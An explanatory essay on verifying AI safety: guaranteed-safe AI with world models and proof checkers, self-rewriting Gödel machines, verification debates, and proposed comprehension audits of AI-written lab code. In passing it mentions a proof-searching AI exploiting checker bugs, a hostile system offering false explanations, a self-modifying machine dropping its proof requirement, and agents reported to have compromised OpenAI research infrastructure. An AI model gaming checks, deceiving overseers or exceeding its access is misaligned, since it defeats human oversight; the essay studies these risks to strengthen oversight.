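A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The proofs about software libraries needed only models of a processor and of Linux, because a crash happens inside the computer, but whether an action harms somebody depends on what happens afterwards outside the computer.

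Suppose the specification is that a car must never touch an obstacle, and the world model makes these assumptions:

- Full braking takes effect at once and slows the car by at least 8 metres per second every second.
- The car's top speed is 35 metres per second.
- Obstacles stand still, and the sensors report their distance correctly from 100 metres away.

At a speed of v metres per second, the car can stop within v²/16 metres. A small controller can therefore guarantee safety by braking fully once the nearest obstacle is v²/16 + 1 metres away, which is 26 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The proof takes a few lines, and it holds for any driving software that the controller can override, including a neural network that nobody understands.

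Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide:

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None needed, because the guarantee covers every possible world |
| Specification | None | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

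The verifier in the guaranteed safe AI proposal can produce either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm, so a "guaranteed safe" system may not be verified in the strict sense.

The guarantee should also allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps justifies about 90 percent confidence, but one covering 10,000 steps justifies only about 37 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving systems for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system that can take over.

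### Trusting a proof from an untrusted source

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain why such a proof could come from an AI system that nobody trusts. They divide the work into finding an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. AI systems could do the rest, but they must not write the proof checker.

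Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof system. A person could read the checker in 50 minutes at ten seconds a line. No AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, so a correct checker will reject any attempt to do so.

Explanations have no such protection. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a hostile system could easily manipulate people's beliefs and manufacture evidence. This risk is the best reason to prefer proof to understanding when the designer is much more capable than the overseer. A competent programmer misdiagnosed AlphaDev's short sorting routine even though nobody was trying to mislead anyone. A system seeking approval could deliberately offer a false explanation that people would find convincing.

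The argument depends on the checker having no bugs. An AI system that searches for proofs may find a flaw in the checker instead, much as program searches found gaps in their evaluators. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. A short checker helps, as does running the proof through several checkers written by different people.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank human-readable proofs one level above proofs that people can't read, but add in a footnote that the lower level is enough for formal proofs. People "need not understand the system or proof", only the verifier's code.

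People would still need to understand the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than understanding the AI system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well. Outsiders could debate a published specification without access to the system's design, and rival countries could check each other's certificates without trusting each other. Tegmark and Omohundro would enforce the requirement with powerful chips that run only programs with a valid proof.

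Tegmark and Omohundro also call this the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable attacker may find it. But the violation may occur only in situations that the axioms allow and the real machine never enters. If the axioms for the car left out its brakes, nobody could prove that the car stops, even though it does. A proof may also exist but be far too long to find, because the number of possible states of even one gigabyte of memory has more than two billion digits.

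### The Gödel machine

The idea of requiring proof from an AI system that redesigns itself is older than today's AI. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about its environment, and its utility function, which is a formula for how well it is doing. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved a theorem of this form:

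```
utility of switching to the new program now
    >  utility of continuing with the current program
```

The machine won't automatically adopt the first improvement it finds, because continuing as it is includes searching for better rewrites. Suppose it earns 1 point a second and has 1,000 seconds left. One rewrite takes 10 seconds to install, doubles the machine's earnings and deletes the proof searcher, so installing it now earns 1,980 points in total. If the searcher would find a rewrite after 100 seconds that triples earnings and also takes 10 seconds to install, waiting earns 2,770 points. The theorem that installing the first rewrite now is better than continuing is then false, and the machine can't prove it unless its axioms are wrong.

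Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite the machine accepts is optimal in this sense, given its axioms and utility function. Nobody has to understand the new code. A rewrite may replace the proof searcher, so a later version could stop requiring proofs if the machine had proved that this would increase its expected utility. Tegmark and Omohundro's ban on AI-written checkers would rule that out.

The machine can easily prove that some rewrites are worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly, such as a change that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install. But it has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove, whether because no proof exists or because it lacks the time and memory to find one. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either, but engineers do a great deal without one. For example,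 Google uses the Lion optimizer although nobody can prove that it trains better models.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting and replaced the proof with tests. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. An agent can edit its own Python code, including its tools and instructions, but not the language model it uses. One round goes like this:

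1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. An agent that can still edit code gets 50 more, and the best ones get another 140.
4. The system archives every agent that can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

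The first agent could only run commands and view or edit whole files. It solved 20 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent. Its improvements included viewing files by line number, making several attempts at a task, and using a language model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues gave up proof because the effect of a change depends on the language model's training and on the task. For example, a tool for running tests might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Their own results support this. They ran the first and the best agent with different language models:

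| Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The same changes to the code added 10 percentage points with one model and 40.5 with another. To prove in advance that a change would help, someone would need a theory of how each language model responds to its tools, and nobody has one.

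Two ancestors of the best agent also scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could in principle accept such a temporary loss, because its utility function includes future rewards. But it would first have to prove that the loss would lead to greater rewards later, and nobody could have known that at the time.

Relying on tests brings back the problems that proof was meant to solve. A score of 50 percent on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the tasks measure coding ability, not safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improvement could amplify flaws that the tests don't measure, and that repeated changes could make an agent too complex for people to understand. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and did not let the agents edit the code that managed the archive and chose parents.

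Other researchers have kept the tests and relaxed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, guides its search by how productive whole family lines of agents are. This makes better use of test results but does not prove anything about the next rewrite, although its designers present it as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

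### Defining "safe" in an open world

The Gödel machine starts with a utility function, and the car has a simple specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that people can supply anything similar for AI systems in the real world. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular testing library and likes formal verification, but objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, that person could instead spend the time thinking directly about what might go wrong.

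The car example quickly becomes difficult because real obstacles include people, who move. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of it, so that nobody has to predict what the person will do. But if a child might step out 5 metres ahead, the car can't provably avoid a collision at more than 8 metres per second (29 km/h). At 2 metres the limit falls to 4 metres per second, and if a person might appear right in front of the bumper, the car is provably safe only when parked. For the car to be useful, somebody has to decide which possible behaviour the proof can leave out, and that decision depends on knowledge of streets and how children behave.

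Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a machine that makes DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to require a proof of safety before they operate, and want AI systems for biochemical design to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving that a sequence is safe would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

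Dalrymple and colleagues also give a more modest version, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification could require the machine to reject any sequence that shares a stretch of 50 letters with a listed virus. This rule is easy to state, probably easy to prove, and worth having, but it would not stop a new pathogen that isn't on the list. Attempts to define "harm" in general face a similar problem. A measurable substitute may track harm well in ordinary use, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute can find cases where it causes harm that the substitute doesn't measure.

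A specification can also use a trained neural network to recognise things that people can't define, such as a pedestrian. The proof then covers whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian, and the specification contains a part that nobody understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both points are good. Even if an explicit assumption about children is wrong, a regulator can find it and challenge it. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The system's accurate model might also be far too complicated for people to audit.

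### Proofs about models and physical machines

Suppose the road is icy and full braking slows the car by only 2 metres per second every second. The controller starts to brake 26 metres from the obstacle, as designed, and the car hits it at about 17 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but it assumed stronger braking than is possible on this road.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised this problem for all software in *Program verification* (1988). Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer, because running it is a physical process.

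Ten computer scientists answered Fetzer angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said he was attacking a straw man, because researchers in the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware and had written carefully about the limits of their methods. Fetzer responded by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but isn't conclusive. Accepting this distinction resolves most of the disagreement. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) concludes that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary.

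Tegmark and Omohundro come closer to that position than the researchers Fetzer criticised. They write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof", and they want to extend proof to hardware, with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. Attackers have already broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. But a proof about a sensor still depends on a model of the sensor, which engineers have to test against real devices.

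*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a broader objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physical laws. Ordinary omissions seem a greater danger than new physics, since an engineer can leave something as familiar as ice out of the model.

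Fetzer mentioned missiles that rewrite their own software in flight, and mockingly invited the critics to ride along and verify the new programs. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1998, offers a practical answer. Each program comes with a proof that a computer can check before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro base their scheme on this idea. A missile could in principle use it to check its new software in flight, but only against a specification that engineers wrote before launch.

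### Proofs that nobody discusses

Alan Turing proved a small program correct as early as 1948, according to McCarthy (1989) in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*. Mathematicians had long relied on each other to find mistakes in their proofs. With this practice in mind, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) objected in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that nobody would read or discuss proofs about programs.

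De Millo and colleagues had good examples of how mathematicians go wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group published contradictory results in topology, and neither could find the error in the other's proof. A third group's proof eventually supported the Americans. A proof checker addresses this problem directly, since at least one of the two contradictory proofs contained an invalid step or a false assumption. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that an automatic verifier would always reject real programs. The proofs for 123 software libraries have shown that this prediction was wrong.

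*Letter to the Editor*, a response from the same year, argued that their observations were excellent but their conclusions were wrong, partly because they had compared sensible engineering with only the most naive form of verification.

Several of those observations still apply. People's requirements for a program start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification can't be formally proved correct. A proof is also worth less if the program and the specification aren't independent. De Millo and colleagues were thinking of programmers who adjust each to fit the other, but the same problem arises when an AI system writes both.

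They also described a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, making any failure much worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected none. An engineer who trusts the proof about the car might leave out the airbags to save money. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this mistake by calling for several layers of protection.

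Guaranteed safe AI would mainly require people to discuss the world model and the specification, both of which could become too large for anyone to judge as a whole. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to handle a related problem, grading AI answers that people can't fully check. Other AI models look for specific errors, and people decide only whether each alleged error is real. Reviewers could check a world model in the same way. A person who can't assess a thousand pages of equations about driving can still recognise that they leave out ice. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives this process may still be wrong. They add that formal verification still requires people to understand how the tools behave and whether the inputs are well specified.

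### Verifying a neural network and the code around it

The car's controller is a short program, but most of the AI systems that worry Dalrymple and colleagues are neural networks. Researchers can prove things about some networks. Take one with a single input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them together. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, which shows only that the output is at most 2. A verifier can do better by splitting the problem into cases:

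| Case | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is positive | at most 1 | 0 | at most 1 |
| x is zero or negative | 0 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

Covering every case proves that the network meets the specification, but each additional unit can double the number of cases, and 300 units could produce about 10⁹⁰. Good methods eliminate most cases without examining each one, but large networks remain very difficult to verify. Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, was far beyond what verification tools could usefully handle.

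Rounding makes it harder to prove things about a neural network. In ordinary arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 1. With the 32-bit numbers that many networks use, it gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. A proof that treats a network's numbers as exact may therefore not hold for the network that runs.

Proving things about ordinary software has become much easier since 2024, and the same may happen for networks. Someone would still have to specify what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues note in their survey of existing methods that specifications for networks are typically about their inputs and outputs. One could prove, for example, that slightly changing the brightness of an image never changes the label a network gives it, but a network that labels every image "cat" would also meet that specification.

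Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly avoid verifying networks. They expect AI developers to use networks to discover algorithms, then extract the algorithms as ordinary code and verify the code. They argue that networks are good at learning, but that conventional programs could run what the networks learn just as efficiently. Hatfield-Dodds expects such programs to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Examples support both views. Google chose AlphaEvolve's short scheduling formula over a neural network partly because the formula performed better, while DiscoRL's learning rule, which exists only as network weights, outperformed existing rules.

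The projects that Keles names as signs of progress in 2026 all concern conventional software or hardware. They include Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about compiled programs, the startup Harmonic's work on C programs and chip designs, and Google DeepMind's work on the messaging service Signal. Similar proofs could cover much of the code around a network, such as the program that trains it, the access controls that protect its weights, or the software that limits what it can do. These proofs would make AI systems more secure, but they would not establish how the trained network will behave.

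The car's controller is also code around a network, and its proof assumes that the sensors measure distances correctly. Many self-driving cars rely heavily on neural networks for this, using them to find obstacles in camera images. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can specify safety for the whole car even if they can't define correct recognition of a pedestrian. But to prove that the car meets the specification, they still have to assume how often the network misses a pedestrian, and for now they get that rate from tests.

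## A proposal to require understanding: comprehension audits

A rule that requires only a proof would let a laboratory release code that no person could explain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a rule that would forbid this. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. If those people couldn't explain the work, the laboratory would have to halt every release that depends on it.

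The proposal concerns the code and experiments used to build AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues worry that AI now produces these faster than people can follow, long before it writes anything too difficult for an expert to understand. A mistake in a training run may be hard to detect in the finished model, and fixing it can require retraining the model.

### Code that fewer people read

AI already writes most new code at Anthropic and Google, and the amount of code has grown too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. Human review has become a bottleneck there, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When Anthropic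 ran this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The engineers who wrote that code had missed those bugs, so automated review is useful, but it would still have missed most of the bugs.

Anthropic calls code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code. If they are right, AI-written code is readable enough, and the difficulty is finding people with time to read it. One employee described days when everything breaks and they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

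OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still had to steer the agents, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These interventions show that somebody was paying attention, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person who doesn't understand an agent's code can still correct the agent because its output looks wrong. Neither company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents write.

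Bodkin and colleagues also collect statements by people at the laboratories. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models, and admitted to barely looking at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first one wrote. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said the company had reached a stage where automatic checks review the agents' output and people deal only with exceptions, and was moving towards one where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

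These statements don't show how common such habits are, and Google says its engineers approve the code that AI writes. But approval may involve little reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop looking closely. The paper also cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

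### Review comments on GitHub

The laboratories' code is private, so Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public code. They studied 2,135 AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, comparing the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in real use, with the nine months to June 2026. Their unit of analysis was the pull request, a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the project.

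They divided the pull requests into three groups. AI-assisted ones carried a trace of an AI tool, such as a label that Claude Code adds. Fleet operators were 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. The remaining pull requests came from other accounts and showed no sign of AI. The last two columns below follow from the study's monthly totals:

| | Reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Average lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
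|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, without fleet operators | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI-assisted | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |
| June 2026, fleet operators | 20% | 0.80 | 732 | 0.59 |

Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for changes with no detected AI. Most of the fall came from changes getting longer. Comments per reviewed change dropped by only about a quarter, but the average change grew by 65 percent without detected AI and more than doubled with it. Reviewers may therefore be giving each line less attention, although the line counts include automatically generated files and copied libraries, which nobody would normally read line by line.

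The differences in review rates also depend on which projects one counts. When Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors, they found that people reviewed 78 percent of changes in June 2026, whether or not AI had helped. In projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44 percent of the fleet operators' changes, compared with 20 percent across all projects. The groups also overlap, because many AI tools leave no trace and the changes with "no AI detected" certainly include some AI-written code.

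Comments are a weak measure of understanding. A reviewer who understands a change may have nothing to say about it, and better code should attract fewer comments. A reviewer can also comment on a change without understanding it, as happened early in the review of AlphaDev's sorting code. Outside the fleet accounts, only 20 to 26 percent of merged pull requests had any comment on a specific line. The study doesn't count general remarks at the end of a review, and it has no record of what a developer asked an agent in private.

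An earlier study of three large software projects found that participation in reviews predicts how many defects turn up after release, so a fall in review comments is a reason to look further. Bodkin and colleagues would use such a fall as one of several clues to which work an auditor should examine.

### How an audit works

Each audit examines one contribution, a meaningful piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment. A contribution may come from hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it.

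The auditors would work inside the laboratory for months, with access to its code and records. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. For up to ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. Nobody has to know everything, but for every important aspect there must be someone who can answer. The required depth varies:

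| Required depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, and the process by which the team made it |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | A model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

A team passes if it can answer adequately at the first two levels. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in understanding that is in a less important area or exists because a colleague recently left. It fails if it shows a significant lack of understanding of anything important. The laboratory must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has shown the auditors that it understands the work. The team can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime. After repeated failures, the unit responsible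 loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, since fear of it would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues would give the people who build on a departed expert's work about two months to regain an understanding of it. Auditors could therefore discover that a program had died, in Naur's sense, before anyone needed to change it.

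Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional audit, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has built a program, mostly with AI, that trains many versions of a model, combines several measurements into one score, and automatically promotes the best version for other teams to use. Every change passed its tests and had a reviewer. The team leader describes the design correctly and gives good reasons for using a single score. Then an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The leader says the program excludes it, but the program actually fills in any missing measurement with the median of the completed runs.

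Suppose three completed runs scored 60, 70 and 80 for safety. A run that crashed before its safety test would be credited with 70, and could rank above the run that scored 60. The team fails the audit because nobody can say whether this has already happened. If the team had turned the auditor's question into a specification that only completed runs may be promoted, a verifier could have caught the error, but someone would first have had to think about runs that stop early.

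In a second fictional case, an engineer can't justify leaving out an odd benchmark result but can describe what happened, the possible causes and the reasons for moving on. The team passes the audit because its mistake is one of scientific judgment. A laboratory would therefore still need other checks on the quality of the work.

### The making of a system and the system made

Comprehension audits do not require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do so reliably. Omitting this requirement makes the standard achievable, but it also means the audits cover the development process much more than the resulting system.

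A team that trained a model with Lion could pass an audit by explaining the optimizer's formula, its settings and the results, though no one fully knows why Lion trains some models well. DiscoRL is a harder case because its learning rule consists of network weights, which would presumably count as a model's internals. Its developers could pass by explaining how they produced and tested the rule, even though the rule itself remained unreadable. If laboratories moved more of their designs from code into trained networks, their staff would have less to explain and could pass more audits while understanding less about how those designs work.

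### What a sample of audits can detect

Auditors can examine only a small share of a laboratory's work. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose n at random, then:

```
chance of finding at least one failure  =  1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
```

If 25 percent would fail, each audit has a 75 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 17 audits in a row find nothing is 0.75 multiplied by itself 17 times, or about 0.75 percent, so the auditors have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits:

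| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, 17 audits would detect a problem about 90 percent of the time. Auditors could also infer little from a single failure about how common failures are, because 17 audits would find at least one 58 percent of the time even if only 5 percent of contributions would fail.

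Random audits can detect a general loss of understanding, but they offer little protection against a single dangerous contribution. If a laboratory produces 1,000 contributions a quarter and 17 are audited at random, any particular contribution has a 1.7 percent chance of being audited. Auditors would therefore also choose some contributions because of their importance or because of warning signs, such as a sudden increase in code with few comments.

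### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

The audits apply the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines as the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does most of it. Without using AI, a person above the threshold can find errors in a plausible answer, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. A person below it may still approve the system's work, but that approval provides little oversight.

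Lin and colleagues want programmers to know a program's assumptions, what must always remain true while it runs, how it can fail, and the reasons for its architecture, but don't expect them to memorise syntax. This is close to what "understood" has meant for the programs in earlier sections. An institution could check this understanding by planting a bug for the programmer to diagnose, or by having the programmer explain the reasons for an extension to the code before writing it.

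Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. This is plausible, since missing knowledge may cause no trouble until something unusual happens. But they support the claim with an argument and a diagram rather than measurements, and they give no method for finding the threshold. Bodkin and colleagues avoid the problem by letting auditors judge each case against written criteria.

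The two proposals also differ on timing. Lin and colleagues want to know whether a person could step in now, so they recommend regular checks. The auditors would ask what the team understood when it approved the work, and would discount anything it learned later. That is the right question if someone has to answer for the approval, but present understanding matters more for a maintainer who is about to change the code.

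Lin and colleagues propose that if people can't reach the threshold, the institution should redesign the work, narrow their role, or give responsibility to someone who can exercise it. Otherwise, the institution is keeping an overseer mainly to have someone to blame.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires a different kind of understanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them in use can understand their capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't make clear how much understanding is enough. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules of this kind largely leave open whether overseers can realistically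 do what is required of them.

A recruiter who oversees a screening system might need to know that it often misjudges applicants with career gaps. The recruiter could learn this without seeing any code, while an engineer who could explain every line of the training program might not know it. The Act also exempts research and development on a system before it goes on the market, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to understand the code that trained it.

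Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Whether tests and AI reviewers would do better

Some engineers think reading AI-written code is a waste of time. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses a July 2026 post by Robert C. Martin, known for the book *Clean Code*, whose strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Martin relied on many kinds of automatic tests and quality measures instead. According to Seemann, he has since backed away from part of this approach.

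Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code is correct, but he concludes that an automatic process only has to do better than people, who also miss errors when they read code, as with self-driving cars. This argument is strong when the decision is whether to accept a program. A team could explain its code well and still overlook a bug that a good test would find, and nobody has shown that teams able to pass a comprehension audit produce fewer serious errors.

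A laboratory could collect some of the missing evidence. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies look back at defects to see how well their oversight worked. A company could count how many defects got past human reviewers and how many got past automatic ones. Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late and don't indicate when to stop.

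They also argue that laboratories shouldn't rely on AI reviewers until someone has shown that these reviewers are adequate. One reason for caution is that in July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Human understanding of the code might not have prevented this either, and Bodkin and colleagues want technical controls on agents as well as audits.

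Tests are less helpful after something has gone wrong, because having seen them pass would not help a developer explain the failure. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer that the court can't imprison a language model but can sentence the person who signed off on the release.

### The cost of an untried method

No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature, and they propose a pilot in which failures would have no binding consequences. Two auditors would conduct 22 audits over about three months. Four people from the laboratory would attend a ninety-minute meeting for each audit, for a total of 132 hours of staff time. Overall, they estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the laboratory, excluding the time needed to introduce the auditors and set up their access.

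These figures leave out the main burden, which is preparation. Any contribution might be audited, so a team would have to understand all its important work in advance, and an engineer who merges eight times as much code as before may not manage that without slowing down. Some delay is intended, since the audits are supposed to stop development when understanding falls behind. But a laboratory that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors, and so will be tempted to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to make the audits mandatory, with accredited auditors whom the laboratory doesn't choose.

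The pilot would also reveal less than it seems to. One criterion for success is that the two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90 percent of the time. If each passed 95 percent of topics, they would agree on about 90.5 percent by chance alone. If they found no gaps, this could mean that the staff understood their work or that the audits don't detect ignorance, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the pilot couldn't distinguish between the two. The organisers could test whether the audits detect ignorance by including a few people who had deliberately not studied the work they were defending.

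### People who only think they understand

An audit is much better than asking people whether they understand their code, because people often wrongly think they do. An auditor's questions would probably expose gaps in understanding like those of the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who left the whole task to AI.

A wrong explanation that sounds right is harder to detect. An auditor would probably have accepted Massalin's flawed explanation of the third instruction in the sign function. It would be better to ask what the program would return for the most negative number if neg replaced negx. The answer is a prediction that the auditor can check by running the modified program, however persuasive the speaker is. Lin and colleagues' planted bugs work in a similar way. Bodkin and colleagues rely mainly on conversation and follow-up questions, but could easily add such exercises.

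The auditors can also be mistaken about their own understanding. In the fictional case, the auditor had prepared carefully enough to know what to ask, but could recognise the leader's answer as wrong only by looking at what the code does. In the pilot, auditors would have about two weeks to learn how the laboratory works and about half a week for each audit. They may use AI to prepare, provided they can justify their judgments themselves. If they relied on an AI-written summary with the same mistake as the team's explanation, the team would pass.
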